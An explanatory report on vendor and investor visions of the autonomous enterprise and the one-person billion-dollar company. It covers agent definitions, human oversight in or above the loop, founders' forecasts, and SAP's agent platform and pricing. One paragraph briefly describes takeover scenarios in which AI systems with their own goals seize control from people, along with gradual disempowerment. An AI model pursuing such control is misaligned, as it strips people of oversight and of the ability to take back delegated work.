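# Industry visions of the autonomous enterprise and the one-person billion-dollar company

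## What the visions promise and the terms they use

The autonomous enterprise is a proposed kind of company in which AI systems do most of the daily work and people mainly set goals and check results. Software vendors and consultancies expect existing businesses to move towards it over the coming years. Some technology executives and investors go further and forecast a one-person billion-dollar company, which would be worth a billion dollars and have a single human worker. Sceptics doubt that the software can handle that much responsibility. Other writers take the possibility seriously and worry that people who no longer do the work of the economy may also lose their say over it.

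All of these views involve handing a company's work and decisions from people to AI systems. A company can hand over one without the other. For example, software can enter a firm's payments for years while a manager still chooses which bills to pay and when. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes between carrying out the individual steps of a process and steering it from start to finish. A person, a rule-based program or an AI agent can do either, and in the boldest visions AI agents do both. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) compares such a business to a self-driving car, whose owner picks the destination and can step in during an emergency but does not drive.

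### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with limited human direction. The tools might include a database search, a web browser, an email account or a payment system. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of the term. Among leading developers, OpenAI emphasizes completing tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) directing its own process and tool use.

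*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 products, used a stricter test. To be included, a system had to work with little oversight, break a high-level goal into smaller ones, act on its surroundings through tools, and cope with loosely worded instructions. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls without help and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

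That power to change things matters most to a business. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, report that a global bank built its own definition around it: agentic AI plans a sequence of actions and carries them out in other systems, altering their records. When a chatbot gets a figure wrong, somebody usually has to act on it before any harm follows, whereas an agent may already have used the figure to change the ledger.

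### One invoice, handled four ways

Suppose a supplier invoices a company for $45,000 of consulting work. Before the company pays, somebody has to check that the supplier is on the approved list, that a purchase order exists for that amount, that the work was done, and that the amount is within the approver's limit.

A clerk opens the invoice, looks things up in two or three systems and asks a colleague when something does not fit.

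A script does it, usually through robotic process automation (RPA), software that repeats fixed sequences of clicks and keystrokes across office programs. The script copies the order number from one screen, pastes it into another, compares two amounts and files the result. Auditors like that it works the same way every time, but Ali and colleagues note that such bots tend to break when the screens change. An invoice that covers two purchase orders will also stop the script unless a programmer planned for that case.

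An assistant helps the clerk without changing the records. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) distinguishes the chatbot, which answers questions in a conversation, from the copilot, which assists a person inside a task. Either could read the invoice, point out that the amount differs from the order and draft an email to the supplier. The clerk still sends the email and books the payment.

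An agent starts from the goal of processing the invoice and works through the steps itself. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on finding the causes of agents' mistakes, records each step an agent took to check an invoice for the same amount. The agent searched the supplier table and found that the supplier was approved and low-risk. It then searched the purchase orders, found one for $45,000 and accepted it as a match.

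Each step looks sensible, but the outcome was wrong because the written procedure the agent followed was out of date. Under current policy, procurement must review any invoice above $25,000. The supplier's record carried a flag about procurement review, and the order showed procurement's approval as pending, but the old procedure did not mention the flag and the agent ignored it. A clerk who had attended the meeting about the new policy would probably have known to send the invoice for review. Much of what people know about their own company is similarly unwritten.

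Real products don't fit neatly into these categories. Ali and colleagues distinguish an agentic system, in which the model decides what happens next, from an agentic workflow, in which a designer sets the order of steps and the model fills in some of them. Most of the corporate deployments they saw were workflows. Vendors also divide the work into narrow tasks. The catalogue in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) has separate agents for capturing an invoice, matching it to an order, handling exceptions, settling disputes and detecting fraud. A company that advertises hundreds of agents may therefore have automated fewer jobs than it has agents.

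### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents are now an ordinary consumer product. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the company's "dots", which it opened to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026, take on continuing duties across a person's apps. One might notice that a recently bought television has dropped in price and start a refund request once the buyer approves. For harder technical work, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, the design of three working electronic devices, and a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research group METR, explains that success at long tasks still falls short of doing a job, because METR's test tasks have clear instructions and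 automatic scoring, whereas most jobs depend on background knowledge and on dealing with other people.

### In the loop and above the loop

Once an agent can make a payment, the company has to decide what role its own people play. A person in the loop approves individual actions before they take effect. In the invoice example, the agent runs the checks and fills in the payment, then waits for the clerk to review it and either release the money or send the case back. Koch and Wellbrock call this a "prepare-and-approve" agent.

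A person above the loop sets goals and policies and reviews exceptions, but does not approve individual actions. For example, a finance manager might let an agent pay any invoice under $10,000 that matches its order exactly, and ask to see everything else. Most payments would then go out without anyone looking at them. Koch and Wellbrock call this pattern a "standard-case" agent and recommend it only after a company has stable measurements and controls. The $10,000 limit is a guardrail, a rule or automatic check meant to stop an agent from taking a forbidden action.

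The consultancy McKinsey (2026) tells companies to decide deliberately where people stay in the loop and where they move above it. Its longer article, *The agentic organization*, clearly expects people to move above the loop. Compliance officers and managers stop reviewing work line by line and instead write policies and watch for outliers, because too much checking would slow the agents to a human pace. McKinsey adds, from its work with clients, that two to five people can already supervise 50 to 100 specialised agents, which is too many for them to read everything the agents produce.

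The company chooses between the two arrangements, and the agent's capability does not determine the choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that can vary while the agent's abilities stay the same. Its scale is based on the user's role, which Staufer and colleagues list as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Someone in the loop is roughly an approver, while someone above it is closer to an observer but also writes the rules.

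A clerk in the loop who knew the new policy might have stopped payment of the $45,000 invoice. A manager above the loop would see the error only if the manager's rules flagged it as an exception, and in this case those rules were out of date. Approval can also fail, because a clerk who has to approve hundreds of correct payments a day may stop reading them.

### Augmentation and replacement

Augmentation means using AI to help a worker do more while the job remains. Replacement means using AI to do the work of a job that the company then cuts or never fills.

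In augmentation, an agent might take over the routine invoices in an accounts department with four clerks, who then spend their time on disputes and unusual cases while the department handles twice the volume. If one clerk later retires and the company does not advertise the post, this becomes replacement, even though nobody lost a job and the software is the same. Such replacement is hard to detect from outside because an unfilled post produces no layoff announcement.

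*Validity Is What You Need* (2025) observes that companies market agentic AI "to replace or significantly augment employees", which leaves the buyer to choose between replacement and augmentation. Koch and Wellbrock argue that small and medium-sized firms should choose augmentation, since many of them cannot find enough skilled staff. They acknowledge that this is a recommendation and that no evidence guarantees that a given deployment will preserve jobs.

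### Five positions and the interests behind them

The forecast of a one-person billion-dollar company is most closely associated with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Confino (2024) reported in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* that Altman described a betting pool among technology executives on the year the first one will appear. Several venture capitalists agree with his forecast. OpenAI sells the agents that such a founder would use, and venture capitalists make their money from young companies that grow large. "Billion-dollar" can refer to a company's valuation (the price that investors put on the whole company), its actual sale price, or its yearly revenue. Altman meant valuation, which can reach a billion dollars long before the company earns close to that amount.

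Software vendors predict that large existing companies will hand their processes to agents. Many vendors and consultancies use the term "agentic enterprise" for a company where agents largely carry out the processes under human supervision. SAP (2026) uses the stronger term "autonomous enterprise" for one "where agents run the business". SAP sells agents, as well as the software that many large companies use for accounts, purchasing and stock. McKinsey uses a similar term, "agentic organization", and sells advice on how to become one.

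These interests overlap. The trade publication Techzine reported that Anthropic's Claude will be among the models behind SAP's agents. SAP named the consultancy Accenture as a partner for its most complex customer migrations, and an executive from another consultancy, KPMG, appeared on stage at its launch event. When a model developer, a software vendor and a consultancy all predict the same future, they may be right, but their predictions should not count as independent evidence. Staufer and colleagues similarly warn of conflicts of interest and hype in published estimates of agents' future value, including McKinsey's.

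A third view comes from chief executives who have turned the prediction into a hiring rule. They usually do this through an AI-first memo, a message to staff that makes AI the default way to do work, often as a condition for new hiring. Bohnsack and de Wet describe a memo from Tobi Lütke of Shopify, which sells software for online shops, telling staff to ask whether AI could do the job before opening a new position. These executives buy AI and in some cases also sell it, and they stand to gain partly from a smaller payroll.

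The sceptics are a looser group of academics, journalists and people who evaluate this software for the companies that buy it. They think the visions promise far more than the products can do, and some are reminded of earlier promises about office automation. *Validity Is What You Need* describes agentic AI as, in practice, multi-step software sold as a service. Ali and colleagues, who write from the buyer's side, say that "vendor claims outrun evidence", although one of the three works at Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on. Vasant Dhar, who studies trust in AI at New York University, told Confino that most founders would not hand AI their most critical tasks, such as analysing a contract with a major client, where a mistake could be disastrous.

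Writers on loss of control, many of them researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, assume the opposite, that the handover might succeed. Some describe gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small replacements, without a sudden takeover. A company that moves its staff above the loop and later finds it can do without some of them would be making one such replacement. Others describe takeover scenarios, in which AI systems with their own goals deliberately seize control from people. Both groups would want to know whether people could still take back the work they had handed over, such as the finance manager's invoices.

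## The case for the one-person billion-dollar company

Altman described the betting pool to Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian at a September conference, probably in 2023, since Confino reported the conversation in February 2024. Altman gave no year for the first one-person billion-dollar company. *The One-person Billion-dollar Company* (Armstrong, 2024) quotes a longer version of the remark, in which Altman also expected ten-person companies with billion-dollar valuations "pretty soon".

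At Anthropic's first developer conference, in May 2025, chief product officer Mike Krieger asked chief executive Dario Amodei when the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear. Amodei answered "2026", and Krieger, who had co-founded Instagram, agreed.

Some accounts add that Amodei was 70–80% confident. traeai's *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*, a write-up of a later talk, traces that figure to the exchange with Krieger. But the automatic transcript in Sozai's *Code with Claude Opening Keynote* contains no percentage, and Krieger immediately goes on to ask for advice for developers. Amodei does not seem to have given the figure on stage, though he may have given it elsewhere.

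In August 2025, after OpenAI launched its GPT-5 model, Fortune quoted Altman as saying that it was "probably possible now" to start a one-person company that would later be worth more than a billion dollars. The claim is hard to test, because a company founded that month might need years to reach that valuation.

Amodei returned to the forecast in May 2026. According to traeai, he said two-person startups had already reached $1 billion and solo founders had reached hundreds of millions, but no solo founder had yet reached $1 billion. He did not name the companies. He also thought it more likely that a small team with AI would do what once took hundreds or thousands of people than that one person would run a billion-dollar company.

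Altman seems readier to declare the bet won. The newsletter Savvy Monk reports that he emailed to say so after the New York Times ran an April 2026 profile of Medvi, a telehealth company with two workers. By December he was making much larger predictions. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he now wants governments to limit how far AI surpasses people, partly because people may struggle to control what they cannot understand. A founder who relies on agents for nearly everything could have the same problem on a smaller scale.

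### What would count as a one-person billion-dollar company

A young company's valuation usually comes from a sale of some of its shares. If investors pay $50 million for 5% of a company, they value it at $1 billion, although nobody has offered to buy the other 95% at that price.

Investors often arrive at a billion-dollar valuation by multiplying annual recurring revenue, the subscription income a company expects to repeat each year. If a founder sells an app for $20 a month to about 417,000 subscribers, the company brings in $100 million a year and is worth $1 billion at ten times revenue. If investors become less optimistic about growth and pay only five times revenue, the same company is worth $500 million, even if it has lost no customers.

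A sale price is better evidence of what a company is worth than a valuation, since a buyer has agreed to pay that price for the whole company. If "billion-dollar" refers to revenue instead, the app company would need ten times its present revenue to qualify. A shop that buys goods for $950 million and resells them for $1 billion would qualify, but might be worth far less than the app company.

Deciding whom to count is just as difficult. A payroll leaves out contractors, who may do the same work as employees. Dan Sutera, a co-founder of the website design startup Muse, told Confino that he would "put an asterisk" next to a founder who reached a billion dollars by hiring contractors for design and coding. Marginal Revolution's *Sam Altman’s prediction has come through* (2026) uses a looser standard and counts a founder who works with a younger brother.

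Outside firms raise the same problem. Every online company depends on people at a payment processor and a data centre, so a rule that counted all of them would exclude every online company. It seems more sensible to count outsiders who do work specific to the company, such as answering its customers' questions, and to leave out those who provide services that thousands of other businesses also buy.

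### Why companies employ people

The economic argument for the forecast starts with Ronald Coase's 1937 essay "The Nature of the Firm". Coase asked why companies employ anyone when they could buy each piece of work on the market. He answered that buying also has costs. A business has to find a supplier, learn the going price and negotiate a contract for each job, whereas an employee agrees once to follow instructions, within limits, in return for a wage.

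Organising work inside a company also has costs, and Coase thought managers would do it less well as the company grew. He expected a company to expand until organising one more transaction internally cost as much as carrying it out on the market.

Agents could reduce both costs. They can search for suppliers and draft contracts, which makes outside work easier to buy. They can also pass work to one another and keep track of it, which is much of what managers do. An agent is an odd mixture in Coase's terms, because the founder buys it on the market like other software but directs it much like an employee.

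Agents will not necessarily make companies smaller. Coase noted that an invention such as the telephone can lower both the cost of buying and the cost of organising, and that its effect on a company's size depends on which cost falls further. If agents mainly help with organising, a large company could take on more work and leave less room for small ones.

Coase also measured a company's size by the transactions it organises, not by its headcount. By that measure, one founder directing thousands of agents would run a large company with a tiny payroll. His theory allows for such a company, but whether it can exist depends on how much of the work agents can do.

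### How much of the work agents can take over

Some solo founders already delegate much of their work to AI agents. Claire Vo runs ChatPRD, an AI tool for people who plan software products. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) reports that the company has more than 100,000 users and, according to Vo, no other full-time human employee. Vo uses nine agents, including one that answers sales enquiries and another that manages her calendar.

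Dana Snyder, who advises charities on fundraising, had no technical background but used AI coding tools to build a software version of her consultancy in six months. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) describes how a charity answers questions about its mission and donors, and an agent given Snyder's method then suggests three names for the charity's giving programme. This used to take a consultant hours. Snyder knows fundraising well enough to judge the suggestions.

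A founder cannot be an expert in everything, however. J.P. Eggers, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, ran an experiment with Microsoft in which business students used agents to try to build startups. Eggers told Nolan that the agents were good at individual tasks and sped up brainstorming, but that nobody in the room had the specialised knowledge to check all the results, so the students had to take much of the work on faith.

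Amodei has pointed to a related limit, known as Amdahl's law. When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up hold back the whole. If agents make a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If agents do 90% of a founder's work ten times faster, the founder gets through about five times as much, because the remaining 10% still takes as long as before. Even if the agents worked instantly, the founder could get through at most ten times as much. To do the work of 100 people, a founder would need to spend personal time on no more than 1% of it. According to traeai, Amodei sees this limit in software teams, which can write three or four times as many code changes as before and then get stuck on review, security and design.

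The agents also cost money. Eggers told Nolan that AI costs at lean startups can quickly become comparable to the salaries they replace, with some monthly bills reaching hundreds of thousands of dollars. This should not stop a company that is already close to a billion-dollar valuation. A bill of $300,000 a month would be less than 4% of the app company's $100 million in yearly revenue. The same bill would be a much bigger problem for a founder still looking for customers. But AI bills are easier to cut than a payroll, and the company does not have to give agents shares.

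James Currier, an investor at the venture capital firm NFX, accepts most of the case for tiny companies but prefers three people to one. He told Confino that people who work alone get lonely and make bad decisions. Better agents might not solve either problem.

### Why software comes first

Currier and Alex Gurevich, an investor at Javelin Venture Partners, told Confino that the first one-person billion-dollar company would probably sell consumer software, because a software company can often serve an extra customer with the program it already has. A carmaker, by contrast, needs more steel and more factory time to sell twice as many cars. Once the founder has built the software, most of the remaining work is updating it and finding users. Gurevich's other candidate was an online shop that sells directly to consumers.

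Business software is less promising. Gurevich expects corporate customers to want regular support and stronger security, which would take up more of the founder's time. Heavily regulated industries have similar difficulties.

AI also makes software economics a little less favourable. If an app sends each customer's question to a language model, the company pays for every answer, so its costs rise with use even though it has hired nobody. Gurevich thought the winning company would probably use AI mainly for its own work rather than sell an AI product.

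### Whether rivals would compete the profit away

If one founder can build a valuable app with agents, other founders can use the same agents to copy it. If competition from close copies eventually pushes the price of the $20 app down to $3, the original company's revenue falls from $100 million to $15 million, even if it keeps every subscriber. At ten times revenue, the company would be worth $150 million, and investors would probably pay a lower multiple for a business in that position.

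Amodei came close to raising this objection shortly after giving his forecast in 2025. In the Sozai transcript, he imagines software so cheap, perhaps 20 cents, that people make it for a single event. He says nobody knows what role startups would then have. If customers can make their own apps for less than a dollar, few will pay $20 a month for somebody else's.

Matt Robinson, a partner at the venture capital firm Accel, argues that the first company to deal properly with a market tends to keep it. Nolan (2026), in *AI is supercharging the timeline from founding to unicorn status*, reports his view alongside Accel's figures on 86 companies in Europe and Israel that have become worth $1 billion since 2023. A fifth of them reached that value within two years of being founded, compared with 5% before the generative AI era. The figures show that valuations now rise faster, but not yet that the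 early leaders will stay ahead. Accel also has an interest in the argument, since it makes its money by backing such companies.

Being first helps most when customers have a reason to stay. A perfect copy of WhatsApp is of little use to somebody whose friends all use the original. Cheap agents neither remove nor create that kind of advantage, so a solo founder would still need a network of users, a trusted brand or something else that a rival's agents could not quickly reproduce.

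The forecast would be correct if just one such company succeeded, even if competition ruined almost every other solo founder. It is therefore a poor guide to what most founders can expect.

### How close small teams have come

Small teams built companies worth a billion dollars well before the current AI tools. The staff numbers and prices below come from Nolan, except those for the dating site Plenty of Fish, which come from Confino. The last column is the price divided by the number of staff.

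| Company | Year of deal | Staff | Price | Price per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram (photo sharing) | 2012 | about 13 | about $1 billion | $77 million |
| WhatsApp (messaging) | 2014 | about 55 | up to $19 billion | $345 million |
| Mojang (maker of the game Minecraft) | 2014 | about 40 | $2.5 billion | $63 million |
| Plenty of Fish (dating) | 2015 | about 75 | $575 million | $8 million |

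WhatsApp came closest in value per worker, although its price included shares promised to staff. A one-person billion-dollar company would need about three times WhatsApp's value per worker and about 13 times Instagram's. That increase is large but not absurd, given how much more software one programmer can now produce.

Plenty of Fish is the most useful comparison because it began with one person. In 2008 its founder, Markus Frind, was its only worker, and the site made $10 million in profit. By the time he sold the company, he had about 75 employees. AI agents might have done some of their jobs, but his case suggests that a founder who can run a profitable company alone may still want to hire as it grows.

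### What the figures on solo founders count

Many people run businesses alone, but most of these businesses are small. Nolan cites US Census Bureau figures for 2022 showing 29.8 million businesses without employees and combined revenue of about $1.7 trillion, an average of roughly $57,000 each. The count includes self-employed hairdressers and drivers as well as software founders. It excludes any company whose founder is on the payroll, because the founder counts as an employee. The figures also mostly predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, so they provide little evidence of AI's effect.

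New companies were already getting smaller before then. Eggers told Nolan that companies in their first year had seven to nine people 15 or 20 years ago, but only three or four a couple of years ago. Part of the reason is that startups began to use outside contractors for marketing, legal work and design, so the number of employees fell further than the number of people doing the work.

The payments company Stripe has more recent figures on high-earning solo businesses. According to International Business Times, the number earning more than $1 million more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the numbers earning more than $5 million and $10 million nearly tripled. Stripe does not credit AI with all of the growth. These businesses are much closer to the forecast billion-dollar valuation than the average solo business in the census, but one with $10 million in revenue would be worth only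 $100 million at ten times revenue.

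## The case software vendors make for the autonomous enterprise

Unlike a solo founder, who can build a company around agents from the first day, an established company has to fit them into accounts, supplier contracts and approval rules built up over decades. Several large software vendors now offer to do this. SAP's offer is the easiest to check because the company published release dates for most parts of it. Chief executive Christian Klein launched it as the "Autonomous Enterprise" in May 2026 at Sapphire, SAP's annual customer conference.

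### How SAP's system fits together

The foundation is a platform with three layers. The first, the context layer, gives agents the meaning of a company's data. An agent working out how much the company owes a supplier, for example, may find one field for the amount ordered, another for the amount delivered and a third for the amount invoiced. A general language model has no information about which one this company's accountants use. SAP addresses this mainly with a knowledge graph, which maps how data fields, business processes and things like orders and suppliers are related. Taylor (2026), in *SAP Showcases the Autonomous Enterprise in Action*, reports that the graph covers more than 7 million fields. SAP adds models trained on its own program code and a data service that brings in records from other vendors' software.

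Forrester's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026), an analysis for technology buyers, describes another part of this layer, called company memory. It turns written policies, chat messages and email approval chains into rules for agents, and updates those rules when an employee overrides an agent. This could have helped with the $45,000 invoice, where the agent followed an outdated procedure. But it could also make rules from changes that people discussed by email and never adopted. Forrester found no customer publicly using company memory in live operations when SAP announced it.

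The second layer is for building agents. In SAP's Joule Studio, an employee describes what an agent should do, such as show the five most important open orders, and the software then writes a technical specification and builds the agent. The third layer, for governance, keeps a list of a company's agents and tracks what they do.

SAP offers a suite of ready-made agents on top of the platform for finance, purchasing, supply chains, staff and customers. Each agent has a narrow task. Each assistant corresponds to a job role and coordinates several agents. Employees instruct the assistants in ordinary language through a program called Joule Work. At the launch, SAP promised more than 200 agents and over 50 assistants "in the coming months".

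### How agents would close the monthly books

At the end of each month, a company's accountants close the books. They record the remaining transactions, correct mistakes and finalize the month's figures. In a group with several subsidiaries, they also reconcile the subsidiaries' accounts with one another.

SAP's guide to the launch describes a Financial Closing Assistant that divides this work among agents. Suppose a German subsidiary sold parts to its French sister company and recorded a sale of €100,000, but the French company recorded a purchase of only €98,000. The work might then go as follows:

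1. An agent posts the routine entries for the month.
2. Another estimates costs that the company has run up but not yet been billed for, such as electricity.
3. Another checks the entries for errors.
4. Another compares the two subsidiaries' books, finds the €2,000 gap and looks for the cause, perhaps a delivery charge that the French company left out.
5. The assistant keeps track of all this and points out whichever step is holding up the rest.

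SAP leaves it to the customer to decide whether the agent may correct the French accounts. A cautious company could require an accountant to approve every correction, while another might let agents fix any gap below €5,000 and show people only the larger ones.

SAP claimed at the launch that its agents could cut the time it takes to close the books from weeks to days, as Computer Weekly's *Sapphire 2026* (2026) reported. By October it was claiming that a related assistant, which combines subsidiaries' accounts, could cut that time by up to 68%, according to MacDonald's *SAP TechEd in 2026* (2026). In the best case, a ten-day close would then take about three days, but a typical company might save much less.

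### Why SAP thinks general models are not enough

Klein opened the launch with a picture of a unicorn with three ears. He said such a picture was 80% correct, which was good enough for his daughter but not for a critical business process.

The problem gets worse when a job has many steps. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each of five steps right, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole job right only about 33% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 95% of the time. Roughly one job in twenty would still contain a mistake, which is a lot for a company that handles thousands of invoices a month.

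Klein also cited a Stanford survey in which almost every company used AI but saw only limited returns. Philipp Herzig, SAP's chief technology officer, blamed this mainly on a lack of context. General models learn mostly from public text, while a company's prices, contracts and approval limits are private.

SAP argues that its software already holds what the models lack: the customer's records, the rules for each process and the permissions that determine who may see or approve what. An outside agent would need its own access to all of this. With badly set permissions, an agent that answers questions about staff holidays might also reveal salaries. This is probably SAP's strongest argument, because it would still apply if the models became much better.

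The direct evidence is thinner. At a later Sapphire event in Madrid, Manos Raptopoulos, who runs SAP's customer business in Europe, described an internal experiment. SAP asked a language model twice for the same simple business application, once with SAP's context and once without. According to Itdaily's *SAP discovers new calling as prophet of the autonomous enterprise* (2026), the version with context scored nine out of ten and the other three. But a language model did the scoring, the experiment covered one small application, and writing an application is different from closing a company's books.

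In October, Klein went further and said that SAP's assistant "doesn't guess". He credited the business data and context that SAP gives it, and said that SAP's agents work inside its existing applications, which follow fixed rules. Those rules can reject an entry that does not balance or a payment above somebody's limit. But the language model can still produce an electricity estimate of €40,000 that should have been €14,000, and the rules would not catch the mistake if both amounts are allowed.

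The fixed rules may be the sensible way to handle a ledger, but they also make the agents less autonomous than the slogan of agents that "run the business" suggests. Ali and colleagues would probably class many of these agents as agentic workflows.

### What SAP has delivered since the launch

Much of what SAP presented in May was not yet on sale. The table compares its position then with what its executives reported in October.

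| Part | At the launch in May 2026 | By late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joule Work, for giving instructions | Phone app on sale; other versions due in the second half of the year | On general sale for phones, computers and browsers |
| Joule Studio, for building agents | Early customers only; general release due by September | On general sale |
| Connections to other vendors' agents | Due by December | Gateway in place |
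| Ready-made agents | More than 200 promised | 300, including partners' agents |
| Assistants | More than 50 promised | 40, including partners' assistants |

SAP has kept fairly close to its schedule for the platform. Herzig says the whole platform is now generally available, according to Tredger's *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI* (2026). SAP is ahead of its promise on agents but behind on assistants. Klein wants more than 400 agents by the end of the year. Some countries got agents later. For example, SAP's Japanese subsidiary began offering standard ones on 1 December, according to クラウド Watch's *SAPジャパン、自律型エンタープライズ向けAI基盤を強化* (2026).

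In October, Klein announced that the autonomous enterprise "has arrived", but the customers SAP quoted alongside him described early steps. The drug company Novartis had recently started piloting an assistant for choosing suppliers, and the food manufacturer Morgan Foods was still "putting the pieces in place". The machinery maker Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen had gone further and could find information in seconds that used to take up to an hour, but the software was helping employees with their work, not replacing them. None of these customers described agents running a whole department.

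SAP's best example is its own business, where it says all 110,000 employees have Joule Work and productivity in finance, personnel and purchasing has risen by about 20%. That would be a large gain, though SAP has an interest in reporting one.

Old software is one reason for the slow start. To use the full platform, a customer needs a recent version of SAP's core software without years of custom changes. Itdaily asked Herzig how many customers were ready, and he could not say whether it was a handful or thousands. A German association of SAP users reported in March that barely 27% would finish moving off the old version before a 2027 deadline. Damen, a shipbuilder that SAP presents as a model customer, took about six years to replace its old system. SAP offers some agents to customers still on the old version if they sign a contract to move, but Herzig warned that this takes much more work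 and is harder to expand.

The strategy already seems to help SAP's sales. Wheatley (2026), in *SAP delivers record quarterly revenue*, reports that revenue from online subscriptions rose 25% to €6.67 billion in the third quarter, and that Klein called AI the main reason customers moved to them. Klein also said hundreds of customers had bought new subscriptions to get access to Joule. These figures show that companies are willing to pay for the option of using agents, but they don't measure how much work the agents do.

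### Why vendors want to charge for actions instead of users

Business software companies have usually charged for each user, or "seat". Suppose a company pays €100 a month for each of 1,000 employees who use a vendor's accounting software, which comes to €1.2 million a year. If the vendor's agents take over enough work that only 600 people need the software, the vendor's annual revenue from seats falls by €480,000, and it falls further as the agents replace more people.

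Klein told Bloomberg that it "would be foolish" to keep charging by subscription when AI is automating so many tasks, Techzine reported. Investors worried more broadly that AI products would compete with traditional software. According to trend.at's *SAP wächst stark im Cloudbestand und wird optimistischer* (2026), that fear put conventional software companies under heavy pressure, though SAP's shares have recovered strongly since a low in July.

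SAP now gives away most of its simpler AI features and charges for what agents do. Customers pay in "AI Units", which they buy a year in advance and which expire after 12 months. SAP's price page lists a rate of 0.02 units for each agent action, a single step such as starting a workflow or writing a response. SAP's *Understanding the Commercial Model* explains the earlier system, under which a personnel package for 20 users cost 10 units a month. Ten units now buy 500 agent actions, however many people work at the company.

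According to Redress Compliance's *SAP Joule pricing in 2026* (2026), a typical agent run takes five to ten actions and costs between $0.40 and $1.80 once a customer has used up the actions included in its contract. At those prices, an agent that runs every hour would cost about $3,500 to $15,800 a year. Redress Compliance sells advice on negotiating with SAP, so it benefits when customers worry about their bills, but even the higher annual figure is well below the cost of a full-time accountant in most rich countries.

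Costs are harder to predict than under the old system, because an agent can keep working at night and a change to its schedule can multiply the bill. ERP Today's *SAP Shifts to AI Consumption Pricing as Agents Threaten SaaS Revenue Model* cites a Bloomberg report that customers already struggle to forecast their spending. SAP replies that customers can monitor their use almost as it happens and switch agents off. Redress Compliance objects that monitoring use does not limit the bill, and advises customers to write a spending cap into the contract.

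Charging for actions is also different from charging for results. If one agent finds the cause of the €2,000 gap in four steps and another needs twelve, the second costs the customer three times as much for the same result. Charging per correctly closed month would move the risk of extra steps to the vendor, but the vendor and customer would first have to agree on what counts as correct.

### Rivals with the same plan

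Constellation Research's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026) objects that other vendors, including ServiceNow, Salesforce, Microsoft and Workday, also hope to coordinate a company's agents, as SAP does. Salesforce sells software for managing customers and calls its agents Agentforce. ServiceNow started with software for handling technical support, and Workday with software for personnel and finance.

The vendors' products look much alike. Itdaily compares SAP's Joule Studio to Salesforce's Agent Builder and ServiceNow's Agent Studio, and SAP's list of agents to ServiceNow's AI Control Tower. According to Techzine, all the major vendors are building or using knowledge graphs. The vendors differ mainly in the records each already has. An agent that handles a refund might start with the complaint in Salesforce and then need the payment record in SAP, so each vendor can reasonably argue that the work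 should begin in its own software.

Microsoft may have the strongest position with users. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) notes that by the spring of 2026 companies were paying for more than 20 million seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. That figure counts people with access, so it is as weak a measure of completed work as SAP's subscription sales. It also shows that vendors can still attract many customers by charging per seat while the AI mostly assists people.

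### The risk of depending on one supplier

Forrester objects most to a policy SAP planned to enforce from 9 June 2026. The policy bars other companies' agents from planning or carrying out actions through SAP's interfaces unless they use a route SAP has approved. It also restricts copying large amounts of data out of SAP. A finance team that wants Microsoft's Copilot to read its SAP ledger would have to send the request through one of SAP's agents, and SAP could charge for the traffic.

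Forrester thinks SAP is closing its system from a position of weakness in AI, and that it could have charged for good products without restricting competitors. It also warns about prices. Until the end of 2026, SAP charges nothing to run agents that customers build themselves, but in May it had not said what several of these services would cost in 2027. By then a company may have built dozens of agents that work only with SAP.

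SAP's executives say the system is open. Herzig told reporters in October that SAP's gateway lets agents from different vendors work together. He added that customers see no need to build their own agent where SAP already provides one. SAP also offers more than 70 AI models and says this choice reduces dependence on any one supplier.

Those replies answer only part of the objection. A customer who can switch models still depends on SAP for the context, permissions and connections that make the agents useful. SAP has a fair reason to control access to a ledger, since a badly designed outside agent could do real damage. But it could check outside agents for safety without charging for their traffic.

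In Forrester's research, 21% of people who choose business software named dependence on a supplier as a top commercial concern, so it does not seem to be most buyers' main worry. It may matter more once a company has used agents for several years. Accounting records are difficult to move to another vendor, but companies do move them. A company that also relied on SAP's company memory would have to move years of corrections and unwritten rules, some of which its own staff might no longer remember.

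## The stages that consultancies and Microsoft expect companies to pass through

In October 2026, most of the customers SAP quoted were still just starting to use agents. A company at that point can follow a stage model, which divides the handover of work to AI into phases, from AI as assistant to AI as operator. Microsoft, McKinsey and Gartner, a research company that advises businesses on technology, have each published one, and all three, like SAP, profit when companies start moving through the stages.

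### Microsoft's three phases

Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) introduced the "Frontier Firm", a company that AI operates and people lead. Microsoft expects companies to become one in three phases:

1. **Human with assistant.** AI helps people do the same work better and faster.
2. **Human-agent teams.** Agents join teams as "digital colleagues" and take on particular tasks when people direct them to.
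3. **Human-led, agent-operated.** People set the direction, agents run whole business processes, and people check in when needed.

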